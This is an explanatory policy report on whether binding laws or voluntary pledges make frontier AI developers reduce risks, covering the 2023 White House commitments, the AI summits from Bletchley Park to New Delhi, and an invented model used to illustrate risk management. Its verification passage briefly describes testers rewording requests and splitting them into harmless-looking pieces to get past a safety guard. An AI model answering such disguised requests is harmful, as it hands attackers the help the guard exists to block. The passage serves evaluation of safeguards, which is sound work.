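# Binding Rules and Voluntary Pledges: Which Make AI Developers Reduce Risks?

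## The instruments compared, and the steps from finding a risk to reducing it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The abilities that make these models useful, such as writing software and explaining biology, can also help someone attack a hospital's computers or work on a dangerous pathogen. Since 2023, governments have tried several ways to get developers to reduce these risks. Ministers have signed declarations at summits, the White House has collected promises from company leaders, US presidents have issued executive orders, and authorities in Europe, China and several US states have written rules with penalties. Observers disagree about which of these instruments changes what developers do.

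One camp holds that developers will reduce risks only as far as law compels them. Its best argument, made in a Fortune commentary (2026), is that a company that slows down alone gives up its competitive position and protects nobody, because its rivals carry on. If that is right, even a developer that wants to be careful needs a rule that also binds its rivals. The camp also objects that developers assess themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, concludes that under voluntary commitments developers write the promises, choose the risks and the tests, revise the text on their own, and answer to no forum for their safety decisions. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, takes the same side.

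The other camp holds that voluntary action is faster, better informed and enough for now. Even the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California have lent support to the claim about speed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development among themselves, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They added that they did not want the agreement to replace legislation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* supports the claim about knowledge. It notes that industry consortia helped to improve safety in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that AI companies could likewise use their own expertise and resources.

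"Enough for now" is the weakest of the three claims. A company can lose at most what it is worth, but a catastrophe could do far more harm to everyone else. *Radical Optionality* concedes to advocates of a market-led approach that developers have some reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would ruin a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason for waiting when he rejected compulsory independent testing in December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to models built overseas if it passed a law alone. His argument is about which government should legislate, not whether a law would work.

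Many participants take positions between binding rules and voluntary pledges. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, treats a pledge as an early stage: companies work out how to keep it, their methods become standard practice, courts can use that practice to judge negligence, and legislators can later write it into law. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says Google prefers voluntary audits verified by an industry-backed body under federal oversight. An article in Lawfare goes further and proposes self-regulatory organisations like those in American finance, whose rules bind their members and need government approval. When the first White House commitments appeared in 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether they would lay the groundwork for regulation or block it.

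### Five instruments

The instruments differ in whom they bind, who checks, and what happens when someone breaks them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration: a statement of shared aims that governments sign | Nobody in law | Usually nobody with formal powers | Embarrassment |
| Voluntary commitment: a company's public promise | The company, by its own word | The company, plus any outsider it lets in | Bad publicity; no authority can enforce the promise as such |
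| Executive order: a US president's instruction to federal agencies | The agencies; companies only where a statute already gives an agency power over them | The White House and the agencies | Officials answer to the president, and a later president can revoke the order |
| Statute: a law that a legislature passes | Everyone within its scope | A regulator, a prosecutor or a court | The penalties in the text, such as fines |
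| Regulator's order: an instruction to a named company under an existing law | That company | The authority that issued it | A fine, or the loss of the right to offer the product |

Statutes and regulators' orders are binding rules for developers because a breach has a legal consequence. Executive orders cause the most confusion because they can require an agency to run a programme while leaving companies free not to take part. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) describes one such order, under which developers "may provide limited access" to new models for a short government review before release.

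A binding rule can demand less than a voluntary pledge. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rest on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. If a rule requires only disclosure, a developer can fully comply by accurately describing a danger, even if it does nothing to reduce it. The pledge that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit has no legal force, but its text is much stricter. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop models that exceed them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary.

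Even a compulsory test can require little of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's staff and tools.

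### One model, followed through the steps

How much a rule or pledge demands of a developer depends on how many of the steps from finding a risk to reducing it are required. Older industries have standard names for these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and lists planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and record-keeping throughout. For AI developers, the process has six steps: identifying the risk, analysing it, setting a tolerable level, mitigating, verifying and governing. Heron, an invented model with invented numbers, will serve as an example for all six.

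Identification means finding out that a model could cause a given harm, and how. Heron's developer builds 100 simulated small-business networks and instructs the model to break in and lock the files, as ransomware gangs do. Heron succeeds in 60 of them, up from 8 for the previous model. The process could have stopped here if nobody had run the test, or if the test had been too weak to reveal the risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have, so a low score may understate what the model can do.

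A score of 60 doesn't measure how much harm Heron would cause. In the analysis, staff work out who would use Heron for attacks, which parts of an attack it would make easier, and how much damage would follow. They estimate that selling Heron without safeguards would lead to 200 additional successful attacks a year. This estimate is uncertain because risk modelling is less mature for frontier AI than for the nuclear industry, and analysts may have to rely on expert judgement where past data are missing. Many developers would find it easier to publish the test score and skip this analysis.

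Whether 200 is too many depends on a limit, which risk-management standards tell organisations to set before they see the results. If there is no limit, or if the developer can raise it after a bad result, any safeguard can count as sufficient. Heron's developer has set a limit of 20 a year. Real frontier developers mostly use a less direct measure, a capability threshold at which they say they will act. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds in different ways, often without a margin for error. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than airlines or manufacturers. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ten gaps filled, and its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks first.

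A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. ISO 31000 uses a wider term, risk treatment, which also covers accepting a risk or passing it to someone else, neither of which makes a ransomware attack less likely. Safety engineers rank mitigations by how well they tend to last, putting safe design first, then guards around the product, then instructions to the user. For Heron, a safe design might mean removing material on network intrusion from the training data, which is expensive and error-prone. A guard would be a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones, and an instruction would be a line in the terms of use. The developer chooses the guard, which stops 95 of 100 attempted attacks in the developer's own trials and lowers the estimate from 200 to 10. A less patient company might have announced the guard without testing it, or released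 Heron before the guard was finished.

Next comes verification. The developer invites outside testers, who reword their requests, split them into harmless-looking pieces and get through far more often. Against them the guard stops only 80 of 100, so the estimate is 40 attacks a year, twice the limit. The developer retrains the guard and the outsiders try again: 94 stopped, 12 attacks a year. Those 12 are the residual risk, the part that remains with mitigations in place. (The arithmetic assumes that an attacker gives up after one refusal. Real ones try again, so the true figure would be higher.)

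If the developer had relied on its own trials, it would have released Heron at 40 while believing it was at 10. Outside checks can also fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block the publication of bad results.

To govern the risk, someone must have the authority to delay the release, watch what happens afterwards and withdraw the model if the estimate proves wrong. This step can fail through neglect if nobody updates the guard as attackers learn to get around it. It can also start too late, because developers often use their newest models inside the company before release, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. If Heron's engineers had been running it for three months before the guard existed, the figure of 12 would not cover those months. The British committee's list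 of gaps includes both controls on internal use and a power to stop.

The mitigation gap is the number of risks a developer has identified but not reduced to a stated level. If tests on Heron revealed four severe risks and the developer brought only the ransomware risk under its limit, the gap would be three. A developer can also narrow the gap by testing less or loosening its limits, so a small gap is reassuring only if the testing was thorough and the limits were not loosened.

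Published advice leans towards the early steps. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, collects 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The largest of its 23 subcategories is testing and auditing, with 127 entries, although a test doesn't reduce likelihood or impact until somebody acts on the result. The count shows what the documents recommend, and the researchers caution that it does not measure importance or how many companies have adopted each measure.

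### Five questions, and the difficulty of the last

Heron's path suggests what to ask of any instrument, whether a summit declaration or a statute:

1. Does the text require developers to identify risks, or also to mitigate them?
2. Who verifies that they have done it?
3. What does a breach cost?
4. What did developers change?
5. Would they have changed it anyway?

Carefully reading the text of a pledge or law is enough to learn most of what it requires, how compliance is checked and what the penalties are. Finding out what developers changed requires evidence of their conduct. The last question is what a developer would have done without the pledge or law, which nobody can observe directly.

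Pledges are hard to evaluate partly because willing companies sign first. Suppose four of ten developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, and only those four sign a pledge to test. If a year later the four still test and the other six still do not, the pledge will seem to have worked even though it changed nothing.

Pledges also tend to restate what companies already do, since promising current practice requires no change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how this makes it hard to tell what a pledge changed. Several developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and at Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them. The promise cannot explain why a company that already had a framework wrote it, but it may explain why that company kept it, or why another company wrote one later. Laws raise the same problem when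 legislators copy existing industry practice. They raise a further one when companies change course while a bill is still under debate, because the effect then comes before the law is passed.

Outsiders see mainly what developers publish. A company may have tightened its safeguards without announcing it, or announced a safeguard that barely works. Byrne (2026) told the British prime minister, in a parliamentary exchange he published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There can be good reasons to redact evidence, such as security, but doing so leaves the public with less to judge by.

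A change in a developer's conduct is stronger evidence that an instrument worked when the change cost the developer money or delayed a product, when it came soon after a specific order, and when the developer made it only where the order applied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies' conduct with their promises. Such a comparison can establish whether a company kept its word, but crediting the promise with the result also requires knowing what the company was doing before it signed.

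## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight promises by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were the first major commitments by leading developers to a government, three years before the White House accord of 2026. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

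The White House presented the promises as temporary, calling them a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The announcement also mentioned an executive order in preparation, which President Biden signed that October. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

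At first, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything already on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, according to the full text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model covered by these promises.

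### Which promises reduce a risk

Two of the eight promises are about finding risks. The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team new models, which means attacking a model or trying to get harmful help from it to discover what it can do. The areas listed for particular attention included biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, through prizes or the "bug bounties" that many software companies already run.

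Two more commitments aim to reduce risks. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. They would keep the weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and watch for insiders who might steal them. They would also label AI-generated sound and images with a watermark or a record of origin, so that fakes deceive fewer people. The labelling promise did not cover text, as GovAI pointed out at the time, so it offered no protection against written disinformation.

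The other four do neither directly. In them, companies promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, to prioritise research on societal risks, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Sharing and publishing may help others reduce risks. The research promise is the hardest to classify, because it ends with a general pledge to "proactively manage the risks of AI" that names no specific risk or measure.

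The introduction to the text states that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release, but none of the eight promises turns that duty into a rule about releases. GovAI noted in 2023 that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to launch a model, or even whether senior staff had to see them. The developer of the hypothetical model Heron could have published the 60 successful break-ins, sold the model without a guard, and still kept its promises on testing and reporting.

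Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, which launched in 2024, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The White House commitments set no minimum time for testing and did not require companies to wait for the results before launching a model.

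### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues assessed what all 16 companies had done. They divided the text of the promises into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, with two to seven indicators per promise. This gave 480 scores across the companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. By that date, the first signatories had had 17 months to act and Apple had had five.

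Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises, which made it hard to decide, for instance, what counts as "protecting children".

For example, the companies had promised to limit access to model weights to people who need it for their jobs, and one indicator required published evidence of such a limit. Restrictions on data or code did not count. OpenAI passed because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere failed. It had stated that only authorised employees who needed access could use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights.

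Anthropic also failed, because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically tie them to the weights. It earned a separate point for other protections, including controls that require two people. Google passed, but the difference seems slight, since the recorded reason is that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes and does not refer to weights. Each such judgement changes a company's overall score by about 3 percentage points and its score for weight security by 33.

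Across all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%) and Apple lowest with four (13%). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 42.5%. Scores were more closely related to membership of the Frontier Model Forum than to signing date. Four of the companies launched the forum, an industry body for AI safety, five days after the July announcement. Its six members took the top six places, while Inflection, which signed in July but did not join, scored 37%.

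The average scores that Wang and colleagues report for each promise were as follows:

| Promise | Main purpose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Finding risks | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Finding risks | 34% |
| Secure model weights | Reducing risks | 17% |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | Reducing risks | 92% |
| Share information | Neither | 53% |
| Publish reports on models | Neither | 64% |
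| Research societal risks | Neither | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems | Neither | 35% |

Of the two promises to reduce risks, labelling had the best result and weight security the worst. Eight companies received full marks for labelling because their main models generate neither sound nor images, but the companies that do make such models still averaged 84%. On weight security, 11 companies scored zero, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, with two points out of three. The headline figures count Palantir among the 11, but the paper's detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not appear to build frontier models. Using that score would raise the average for weight security from 17% to 23%.

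Companies' incentives to disclose may explain part of the contrast. They have strong reason to publicize a watermark, since it helps only if people know to look for it, but some reason to keep quiet about how they secure their model weights.

### The companies' own account

Eight of the 16 published an account of how they had kept the promises. Anthropic went furthest, with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Google developed SynthID, a tool that watermarks content from its models and can later identify it, and widened its bug bounty to cover attacks on generative AI. Amazon said that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. OpenAI set up a network of outside experts for red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release.

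MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for outsiders. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, said the promises had become a foundation for work with governments around the world.

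Companies and researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as keeping a promise. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited this under public reporting instead, because for information-sharing they wanted evidence that companies shared things they did not make public. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but received no points for red-teaming because it had not shown that the exercises were structured or covered the listed risks. The exercises may well have found real flaws, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they had.

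Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the developers' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. He thought these bounties arguably complied because the promise was so loosely worded. He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

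The two assessments contradict each other on OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said the bounty excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues awarded OpenAI the point for including them, citing a company document from 2023. A promise with an agreed test of compliance would have left less room for disagreement.

### Secret work, old work and the missing comparison

A company that guarded its weights closely but published nothing received the same zero as one that left them unguarded. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept their other promises privately. They still relied on public evidence because the promises were prominent and public, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Using only the companies' own publications was also fair, because each company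 could decide what to release. Every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose as much without helping anyone steal their weights.

These reasons justify marking a company down for silence, but silence does not show that its security was poor. The 17% is the share of weight-security measures that companies had documented to the researchers' satisfaction, and the share in place could have been much higher.

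Scores based on public evidence can also overstate a company's performance. The researchers read documents and did not test whether the safeguards worked. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, which required little more than joining.

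The study is less useful for judging what the companies would have done without the promises. It has no scores for companies that never signed, and none for the signatories before they signed. Its automated search for evidence covered material from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first announcement. Some points are based on even older material, and the White House promises cannot have caused the actions it describes. Salesforce earned its child-protection point for a role in a task force, based on a 2019 document, and Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and a teaching programme that it had described in 2022.

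Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its businesses already fitted the promises better. If so, the White House had mostly begun with the companies that found the promises easiest to keep. The higher scores do not show that signing early made companies more careful, since the September group had only two months less to act. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to publish a report, perhaps after six months, partly to clarify what it changed because of the pledge.

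### What happened to disclosure afterwards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Klyman and Bommasani also work, gives some idea of how many zeros for weight security were due to companies not disclosing their measures. The index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and conduct. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, scored 13 of them and sent each of the 13 its draft scores for comment. Eight of the 13 disclosed measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. The researchers attribute the improvement on the earlier study to new disclosures prompted by the index.

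Some of those companies may have had the measures in 2024 without disclosing them, while others may have introduced them later. Only six of the 13 had signed the White House promises, so at least two of the eight disclosed their measures without having made the promise. Persistent questions from outsiders seem to have prompted disclosures that the promise alone had not.

The average overall score on the index, by contrast, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index report, treats the fall as a sign that companies grew less transparent. They probably did, but the size of the fall is misleading because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all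 three scored poorly. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. This comparison removes the effect of the newcomers, but the new questions still affect the figures. Companies that stopped publishing information provide clearer evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

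Much of the index covers matters that the White House promises never touched, such as training data, so a lower score does not in itself mean that a company broke a promise. The indicators on risk are more relevant. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Amazon, Google and Meta did not get the point for this, although Wang and colleagues had credited all three with reporting safety evaluations in 2024. IBM moved in the opposite direction, from a fail to a pass. The two studies measured different things, so the results for Amazon, Google and Meta are not evidence of backsliding.

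The companies disclosed even less about how they reduced risks than about how they found them. Eight listed the safeguards they had added after a model's initial training, and five explained which risk each safeguard was for. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. For most of the companies, readers could learn that a safeguard existed but could not judge how much risk remained.

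All three companies that published such evidence had signed the commitments in 2023, which is a mildly encouraging sign for the commitments. But signing did not reliably predict how much a company disclosed overall. Writer and AI21 Labs never signed, yet they scored 72 and 66, higher than every signatory except IBM, which scored 95. Two other non-signatories, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score, 14. Wan and colleagues found a stronger link between disclosure and the type of customer. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know more about it before they buy. If so, IBM had a commercial reason to publish regardless of its commitments to the White House.

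## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, and the British pledges of 2026

Nearly all the companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 were based in the United States. Britain wanted to involve other governments too, including China's, and hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the later summits. Governments signed a declaration at each summit, and companies made separate promises. The promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul went further on mitigation than anything in the White House text.

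### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats* (McElroy, 2023) reported that 28 nations agreed the Bletchley Declaration and that the governments present, including those of the US and China, wanted to make developers responsible for preventing misuse or loss of control. No major government refused to sign, partly because signing required so little. The declaration assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their most powerful models. It encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities, but set no standard for those plans and did not require anyone to carry them out.

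Shortly before the summit, several leading companies published descriptions of their safety policies at the British government's request. At Bletchley, developers made a more concrete promise to let governments test new models before release. China had signed the declaration but did not join this agreement.

In April 2024, almost six months after four major developers agreed to pre-release testing, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British testing institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The three had set no date for granting access and faced no penalty for the delay.

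### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, governments signed two main texts, and China signed neither. In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A larger group of 27 nations promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they would decide together when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk "without appropriate mitigations", for example by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

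If governments had agreed on those thresholds, developers would have had a limit they had not written themselves. The governments gave themselves until the next summit to develop proposals, but the Paris declaration nine months later contained no thresholds.

Companies made a separate pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Two are from the United Arab Emirates, two from South Korea and one, Zhipu, from China. By February 2025, the official list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown to twenty, with the addition of 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

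Signatories promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they adequately mitigate it, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They would also describe the mitigations that would keep a model below the thresholds. If a model reached a threshold, they would keep developing and deploying it only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

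Each company was to publish all of this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. The signatories also repeated the eight White House promises, from red-teaming to research on societal risks, in nearly the same words. Companies that had never dealt with the White House, such as Naver and Mistral, therefore made those promises too.

The Seoul text ties the decision to release a model to the risks its developer finds, which the White House text did not do. Under it, Heron's developer would have had to improve the guard or hold the model back, because the estimate of 40 attacks a year exceeded the limit of 20.

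The pledge is strict about what a company must do once a model crosses a risk threshold, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model has crossed one. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They must also explain how outsiders take part in checking their safety work, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that none do.

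### Who met the Paris deadline

Publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check, since a company either has a public framework or does not. The list below gives the frameworks' publication dates and a 2025 count by METR, the research group whose comparison of safety policies appeared earlier. METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks.

| When the company published | Signatories |
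|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (four days before the summit) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, by the opening day of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft; xAI in draft |
| Also in METR's 2025 count | Nvidia |
| Absent from METR's 2025 count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

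About half of the signatories therefore published a finished document by the deadline. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company did not replace it with a full version until August 2025. Signatories that missed the deadline faced no consequence beyond criticism from the researchers who were tracking compliance.

None of the three Chinese signatories appeared in METR's count. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes promises that Chinese companies made at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise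 to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

The Chinese pledge covers testing and repair, but Zhang and colleagues report that it contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. They also note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without disclosing the tests. The closest Chinese counterpart to a Seoul framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that had not signed in Seoul. In July 2025, it and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. The framework's "yellow lines" give early warning that a model is becoming dangerous, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk, at which point a developer may have to restrict further development or release.

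Frameworks published after 2025 are weaker evidence for the effect of the Seoul pledges. Since 1 January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice asks for a similar document. An American company that published its first framework in 2026 may have done so to obey the law.

### Paris and New Delhi

The organisers had dropped "safety" from the summit's name when the French government opened the AI Action Summit on 10 February 2025. Around 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which dealt mainly with access to the technology, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not ask whether companies had kept them.

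The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. In his speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. Their opposite complaints suggest that it had become hard to write a safety text that all the leading AI powers would accept. Companies made some new promises in Paris, including on the environmental effects of AI, but none on severe risks that went beyond those made in Seoul.

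The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. They and China were among more than 80 countries and organisations that endorsed its declaration, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI, including skills, scientific research and access to computing power. As in Paris, the declaration was non-binding and the governments set no limit on severe risks.

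Developers made two voluntary promises in New Delhi. They would share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in work, and they would improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Testing in more languages could matter for safety, because a safeguard that stops a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Tamil. But the promise covered only testing, so developers could decide whether to fix any failures they found.

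### Institutes, a scientific report and a common format

The declarations themselves changed little that anyone can measure. Defenders of the summits point instead to what grew up around them.

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced models at the time of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to coordinate this work. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models before and after release, by agreement with developers. Such an institute can find a weakness and help the company fix it, but it cannot order a fix or stop a release.

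Bletchley also led to an international scientific panel under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It published an interim report for Seoul, the first full International AI Safety Report shortly before Paris, and a second before New Delhi. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) hoped that the panel would become a permanent organisation assessing what advanced models can do. The reports give governments without their own technical staff a common account of the risks and ways to reduce them, but developers can decide for themselves how to respond.

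The Carnegie Endowment also credited Bletchley with spurring other governments to act, citing the executive order on AI that the White House issued days before the summit. The summit may have influenced the order's timing, but it cannot have been the main cause, because the White House had announced in July that it was preparing an order.

The same difficulty arises with the safety frameworks. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the Seoul pledge mostly restated existing policy. All three had written their frameworks before anyone signed it, and the pledge plainly drew on them. Its thresholds tied to dangerous capabilities, with mitigations prepared for each, were already Anthropic's approach in 2023.

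Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline fell. Nothing else in the calendar explains why five companies in three countries finished the same kind of document at about the same time. Some of them, such as Microsoft, would probably have written one eventually, since their closest competitors already had. The case that the pledge had an effect is stronger for G42, Cohere and Naver, which were further from the small group of American companies that had started the practice.

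So the pledge very likely led several companies to publish frameworks sooner, and it may have produced a few frameworks that would not otherwise exist. But its influence was limited, since METR counted eight signatories without a framework. A published framework is evidence that a company plans to mitigate risks. Whether the company reduces any risk depends on what the framework requires and whether staff follow it when a release is at stake.

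The summits' most lasting result may be the common format for frameworks that describe how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will apply. California and New York require these frameworks by law, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators do the same. Legislators could have copied the format from Anthropic or OpenAI without any summit, but it was easier to impose as a general duty after companies from several continents had agreed that they could meet it.

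### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain returned to voluntary promises in September 2026, this time through King Charles III, who invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the participants. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then negotiated a text with them in confidence and published it on 4 December.

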